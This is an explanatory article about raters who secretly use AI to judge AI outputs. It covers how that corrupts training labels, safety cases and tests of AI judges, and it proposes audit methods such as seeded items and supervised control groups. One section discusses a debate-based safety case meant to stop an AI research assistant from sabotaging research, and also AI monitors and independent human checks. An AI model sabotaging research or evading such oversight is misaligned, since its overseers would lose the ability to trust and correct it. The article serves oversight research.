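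Similarity also limits what a model can learn from an AI's labels. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the smaller models averaged 79.2%. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes, and this pattern was weaker but still present after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. A rater who copies labels from the model being trained would therefore give it little new information.

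### What a debate-based safety case assumes about its judges

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe for a given purpose. Buhl and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. They want to show that training by debate would make the AI honest often enough that it could not sabotage the research. One of their key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they have to settle.

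The sketch uses a simulated judge, a model that imitates human judgement, to decide which debater wins. The argument therefore needs evidence that people's systematic errors are limited and that the simulation adds few of its own. Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors because random ones should cancel out during training.

Hidden delegation can turn random errors into systematic ones. In the three-rater example, the unaided raters' mistakes were unrelated, so a large enough panel would remove almost all of them. If each rater delegated half the time, even a very large panel would still be wrong on the 5% of items that the AI gets wrong. A simulated judge trained on these verdicts would learn the AI's mistakes as if they were human judgement, and training would reward debaters for exploiting them.

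Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in trial debates, including on mathematical questions with known answers, but caution that good results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Hidden AI use would make these results even less reliable as a guide to how judges perform on such questions. A judge who secretly consults an AI that excels at mathematics would score well, and the developer would attribute the score to the judge's own ability. On an open research question, the same judge might repeat an AI's mistake, and the developer would not have learned of this risk from the earlier test.

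Buhl and colleagues limit the sketch to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, where they expect people to have less systematic bias. They still expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure, and they conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. They discuss judges' emotional biases and failures of reasoning, but not judges who secretly consult another AI. A developer who relied on such an argument would also need evidence about whether judges do this.

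### Where people still anchor the process

One could argue that this matters less each year because developers rely less on human labels. AI can already do some labelling better than the people it replaces. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reports that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers at classifying 6,183 tweets and news articles, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

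*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that AI agreed with human annotators about as closely as those annotators agreed with each other, while 165 online workers agreed with the annotators less. So on simple classification, a worker who secretly delegates to AI may well improve the data. But the researchers still used human annotators as the standard of comparison.

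Some training needs no labels. A model can learn to write code by trial and error because a computer can check whether a program runs and prints the right output. But as 凤凰网 explains, no such test exists for the quality of a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed grading criteria for such work. In one such project, Katya's first, several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and lists of what made an answer ideal.

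Having people write the grading criteria moves human judgement to an earlier step. An AI can use the criteria to grade any number of answers, so a mistake in them does more harm than a mistake in one rating. If a professional has a chatbot write the criteria for reviewing scientific comparisons of two methods, and the chatbot leaves out whether the researchers tuned both, every comparison that is unfair in that way can earn full marks.

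Human judgement also remains the standard for measuring what people prefer. A model may predict their preferences very well, but a developer can confirm this only by asking people who answer for themselves.

Taylor, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, notes that developers also increasingly use AI systems after training to monitor the written reasoning of other AI systems. The institute's 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, recommends keeping some checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the rest. A person could be such a check only if they judge independently, without consulting the monitoring model.

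As AI does more of the labelling, developers often use the remaining human labels to test the AI judge. Suppose an AI judge is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, people are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The judge and the people should agree on 77% of items (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). If people secretly copy half of their answers from the AI judge, measured agreement rises to 88.5%. The developer would conclude that the judge matches human judgement much more closely than it does, and might stop checking it with people.

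## Running a human evaluation programme when raters may use AI

An organisation that hires people to judge AI answers can't watch all of them work, but it can arrange the work so that hidden delegation affects something it measures. The steps, in order, are to decide which judgements must be unaided, keep a supervised group without AI, give the other raters an AI assistant that logs its use, record each rater's verdict before showing the AI's, mix in seeded items, compare the groups, and act on the result. Researchers and employers have tried most of these steps separately, but the full sequence is only a proposal.

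### Deciding which judgements must be unaided

Unaided judgement matters most when an organisation measures an AI against human judgement, for example by asking which answer users prefer or by testing an AI judge. The researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed made a similar distinction. Of the 120 who said when online workers should be allowed to use AI, 61 named uses they could partly accept, such as polishing wording or answering factual questions. Another 14 would never accept it, often because they saw no reason to hire people if AI output would be enough.

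The list of judgements that raters must make without AI should be short, because unaided work is slower and people may be less accurate than the AI. If the ban also covers tasks where it has no clear purpose, raters may stop taking it seriously where it matters. But leaving a judgement off the list just because AI usually gets it right is also a mistake. As the three-rater example showed, raters who delegate can be more accurate on average and still confirm the AI's own errors.

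### Keeping a supervised group without AI

To tell whether delegation has changed the results, the organisation needs to know how people do on the same items without AI. A written ban doesn't provide that baseline. In Kim and colleagues' survey, more than a fifth of ICML reviewers who were banned from using AI said they had used it anyway.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a good basic design. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes without AI suggestions, and the researchers compared these labels with those of three groups who saw suggestions in different formats. But withholding suggestions doesn't stop an online worker from opening a chatbot in another window. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to consider laboratory or supervised online sessions when they need authentic human answers and can't otherwise prevent AI use.

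Supervision is expensive, so the supervised group will be small. Comparing it with the other raters can mislead if its members differ from them. In-house experts, for example, may outperform online workers for reasons unrelated to AI, and the gap would then look like delegation. The organisation should therefore draw the group at random from its ordinary raters and give it the same items, pay and time as the rest. People may also work harder when someone is watching. Supervising a few raters who are allowed to use AI would show how much of the gap comes from being watched.

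### Giving the other raters a logged assistant

Raters who have an approved AI tool have less reason to use another in secret, and the organisation learns which model they consulted and what they asked. NeurIPS is testing such a tool in its randomised 2026 experiment, where the same volunteer may review one paper with the tool and another without it. The tool logs everything reviewers type and all its answers. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each came from. The conference had published no results by early December 2026.

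The same reviewer can work under different conditions, so differences between reviewers should distort the comparison less. But nobody supervises the unassisted reviews, and Kim and colleagues point out that providing a tool doesn't ensure reviewers use only that tool. A rater with an empty log may have worked alone or used a private chatbot. Watermarking the items would catch some raters who paste them into an outside AI.

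Another kind of assistant comments on the reviewer's draft without access to the paper. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes one for language-technology conferences. It checks, for example, whether criticisms are specific and verifiable, but suggests no criticisms of its own. In 120 reviews from March 2026, it flagged 209 comments, and the reviews scored better after reviewers edited them. The tool itself produced those scores, so they are weak evidence that the reviews improved.

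### What raters object to

Some employers monitor the whole computer instead of a single tool. Tangermann reports in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, though it is unclear whether it caught them through the software.

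Workers have objected to this kind of monitoring. In an open letter to OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic and others, reported by Verdict, they complained of constant surveillance through keystroke logs and screenshots. In April 2026, *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reported that workers had sued Mercor for collecting and exposing personal data.

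Pay is another grievance. Ngo (2025) reports in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* that Mercor ended a project with thousands of contractors and soon offered them another at $16 an hour, down from $21. The Dutch research organisation SOMO cites media reports that contractors working on Google's Gemini lost their jobs after raising concerns about low pay and working conditions. Two respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues thought that workers use AI less when they have fair pay, meaningful tasks and realistic time limits, but nobody measured this.

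Monitoring can be useful. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) cites research in which accuracy almost doubled on some tasks when researchers used data on how trusted workers behave. But that research predates chatbots, and a keystroke log can't show whether a rater is reading the answer from a phone. Logging only the assistant is less intrusive. NeurIPS also replaces names in its logs with random strings, which protects reviewers but prevents anyone from using the logs for discipline. An employer that wants to use logs that way should tell raters beforehand what it records and who will see it.

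### Recording the rater's verdict first

Raters should be able to open the AI assistant only after saving a verdict. The organisation can then count how often raters change their verdicts and, on items with known answers, check whether the changes make the verdicts more accurate. Suppose raters correct 12 wrong verdicts out of 100 after seeing the AI's answer but change 5 right ones to wrong ones. The AI has helped overall, but those 5 verdicts show where it misleads people.

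Raters have to judge each item and then reconsider it, which takes extra time. This process fails if they consult a private AI before the first verdict, or if they keep their first answer to look consistent. ICLR's rule may encourage reviewers to keep their first answer, because it treats a substantial mismatch between a reviewer's original assessment and the final review as misrepresentation. An evaluation programme should let raters change their minds without penalty, or their second verdicts will add little information.

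### Seeded items in airports and online work

Airport screeners look for bombs and guns that almost never appear, and people miss more threats when threats are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. The screener finds out whether they caught it, and the airport records their hit rate. At many airports, EU regulation requires screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

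*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines whether the test images shown to airport screeners look real. Screeners at one European airport had an average hit rate of 88%. The researchers argue that more frequent threats and regular feedback should improve detection, but they did not test this. Screeners rated 34% of the images as having a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who notices that an image looks fake can score a hit without searching properly. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. This suggests hiding a seeded flaw inside a full-length answer, so that its surroundings are realistic.

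Researchers who hire online workers have long used known-answer questions in the same way. *Pushing the Boundaries of Crowd-enabled Databases with Query-driven Schema Expansion* (2012) describes an experiment in which workers classified 1,100 films, 100 of which had known answers. Workers couldn't tell which these were, and the system excluded anyone who repeatedly got them wrong. The researchers concluded that such questions can improve quality when many correct answers are available, though the job took notably longer. They warned that such checks are usually impossible for matters of perception. Seeds can therefore test whether a rater notices a false step in a proof, but not whether they correctly judge a paper's importance.

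Advice on how many seeds to use varies. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites a recommended share of 10% to 20%. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of seeds should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 20 seeds for 400 labels. The organisation pays workers for answers it already knows. It also has to keep writing new seeds, because workers recognise repeated ones, and *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can collectively identify seeds.

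Some of the seeded answers must contain no errors, so that the programme can measure how often raters flag sound answers. A rater who calls every answer unsound will catch every planted error, so the catch rate means little without this false alarm rate.

### Seeds that an AI can't solve

Neither precedent anticipated raters who use a capable AI, and these raters will pass every seed the AI can solve. In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) inserted logical contradictions into conference papers and reported that an AI review system detected such errors well, so a reviewer who delegated to that system would look diligent on those papers. If unaided raters catch 80% of seeds and the AI catches 95%, delegating would raise a rater's score.

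Some seeds must therefore contain errors that current models miss but people can find. The organisation could write candidates, run several popular models on each one a few times, and keep those whose errors the models usually miss. A single run isn't enough because a model that misses an error once may catch it on the next attempt. The supervised group should then try the remaining seeds, since people may also miss the errors that models miss. In the machine-learning test, only one of 79 reviews identified the planted flaw, so delegation could hardly have lowered the catch rate.

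Suppose unaided raters catch 80% of the chosen seeds and the models catch 10%. If raters delegate a share d of their judgements and copy the answer, they catch:

0.8(1 − d) + 0.1d = 0.8 − 0.7d

A catch rate of 60% would then mean that raters delegated about 29% of their judgements. If a new model catches half of the same seeds, the same amount of delegation lowers the catch rate only to 71%. Once a model catches 80% of them, delegation no longer changes the catch rate. The organisation should therefore run the seeds through each popular new model and replace those it catches.

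### How many seeds are enough

The number of seeded judgements needed in each group depends on the two catch rates, p and q, that the organisation wants to tell apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two groups with equal catch rates would appear to differ one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, at 80%. For catch rates of 80% and 60%, n is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 seeds per group. If seeds make up a tenth of the work, each group has to judge about 800 items.

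Detecting smaller differences takes many more seeds. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 290 seeds per group. In the ageing-seeds example, where the same delegation lowers the catch rate only to 71%, the number needed per group rises from 80 to about 390.

The formula also assumes that every judgement is independent, but one person's results tend to be similar because some raters are better than others. If each rater judges ten seeds and their results on any two correlate at 0.1, the number of judgements needed rises from 80 to 80 × (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 152. Spreading the seeds over more raters reduces this increase.

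### Matching a model's known mistakes

A low catch rate can also come from carelessness. To tell careless raters from those who copy a model's answers, the organisation can count how often a rater gives the same wrong answer as a particular model on items the model is known to get wrong. Raters who copy that model tend to match its errors more often than careless raters, whose mistakes vary.

Suppose that each of 20 such items has four possible answers, and that unaided raters choose the model's wrong answer 10% of the time. An unaided rater would match the model on about two items, and a rater who copies the model's answer half the time would match on about 11 (20 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1]). If the organisation questions anyone with eight or more matches, it will question about 94% of raters who copy half the time and about one in 2,400 unaided raters.

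Those figures assume every honest rater has the same 10% chance of a match. In practice, some people find the model's wrong answer more tempting than others do, so honest raters would reach eight more often than the figures suggest. The 10% must be estimated from the supervised group. The test also misses raters who use a model with different errors, and it works less well on yes-or-no items, where any wrong answer matches the model's wrong answer. A high score is a reason to ask the rater how they worked, but it doesn't prove they copied.

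This test is only a proposal. Zhang and colleagues have developed a related method that needs no known answers. It rewards a rater for agreeing with a colleague on the same question, then subtracts their agreement on different questions to which a model gave the same answer. A rater who only copies that model scores about zero. In tests on two sets of real labels with simulated cheats, the method was more robust than the alternatives. It works best when the organisation uses the same model as the cheats. Raters who work out their own answer and then mix it with the AI's are harder to detect, and catching them may take many verified answers.

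### Comparing the groups and acting on the result

The organisation can now compare the supervised group with everyone else on both kinds of seed.

| How the other raters compare with the supervised group | Likely explanation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| About the same on all seeds | Little delegation, or too few seeds to see it | Continue, and replace old seeds |
| Better on seeds that AI solves, worse on seeds that AI misses | Raters are passing on the AI's answers | Move this judgement to supervised sessions |
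| Better on seeds that AI solves, no worse on the rest | Raters are using AI and checking it | Allow AI openly for this judgement |
| Worse on all seeds | Haste, tiredness or lack of skill | Change the workload, pay or training |

The organisation should decide how it will respond to the results before it sees them, because inconvenient results are easy to explain away. It should also be prepared to find that people do better with AI. King and Worthington's AI reviews ranked above those of paid experts, so banning AI may sometimes make judgements worse.

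Organisations may also fail to act. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 researchers had seen signs of AI use. Of these, 29.5% took no action against the workers, and 13.6% kept suspect answers without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend analysing the data both with and without the suspect answers and reporting how answers were excluded. When the evidence is only statistical, retraining raters, as airports do with screeners, is fairer than dismissing them. A large enough bonus for catching seeds would also give raters a reason to check.

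### The same steps with unpaid reviewers

Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that peer reviewers are mostly early-career researchers who work unpaid and are already overburdened. A conference can't ask them for hundreds of extra judgements, so it would need a lighter version.

| Step | In peer review | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choose unaided judgements | Reserve the recommendation and the first list of objections for the reviewer | Surveys show support; effect on accuracy untested |
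| Supervised group | Pay a few dozen randomly chosen reviewers to work in a monitored room | Proposed |
| Logged assistant | Build a tool into the reviewing website | Trial under way at NeurIPS |
| Verdict first | Save the scores before the tool opens | ICLR requires an original assessment; effect on accuracy unmeasured |
| Seeded items | Circulate a few papers with planted flaws | Tested as a measure of reviewers, but only proposed as a check on delegation |
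| Known-error agreement | Check whether reviews repeat false criticisms that popular models make | Proposed; a related method tested with simulated cheats |
| Compare and act | Adjust the next year's rules or workload | ICML compared two policies, without a supervised group |

Planting a flaw in a real submission could harm its authors, so the conference would need papers that their authors had donated for the purpose. These should be unpublished, or a reviewer could find the original online. The conference should also announce in advance that some papers are tests, because reviewers may resent a test they discover by accident.

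Two groups of 80 seeded reviews would add less than 0.2% to ICML's 90,822 reviews. At four hours each, they would take 640 hours, and reviewers outside the supervised group would do half of that work unpaid. A reviewer with five papers might see at most one seed, so the conference would learn almost nothing about that person. It could therefore use seeds to find out whether its policy works, but not to decide which reviewers to punish.
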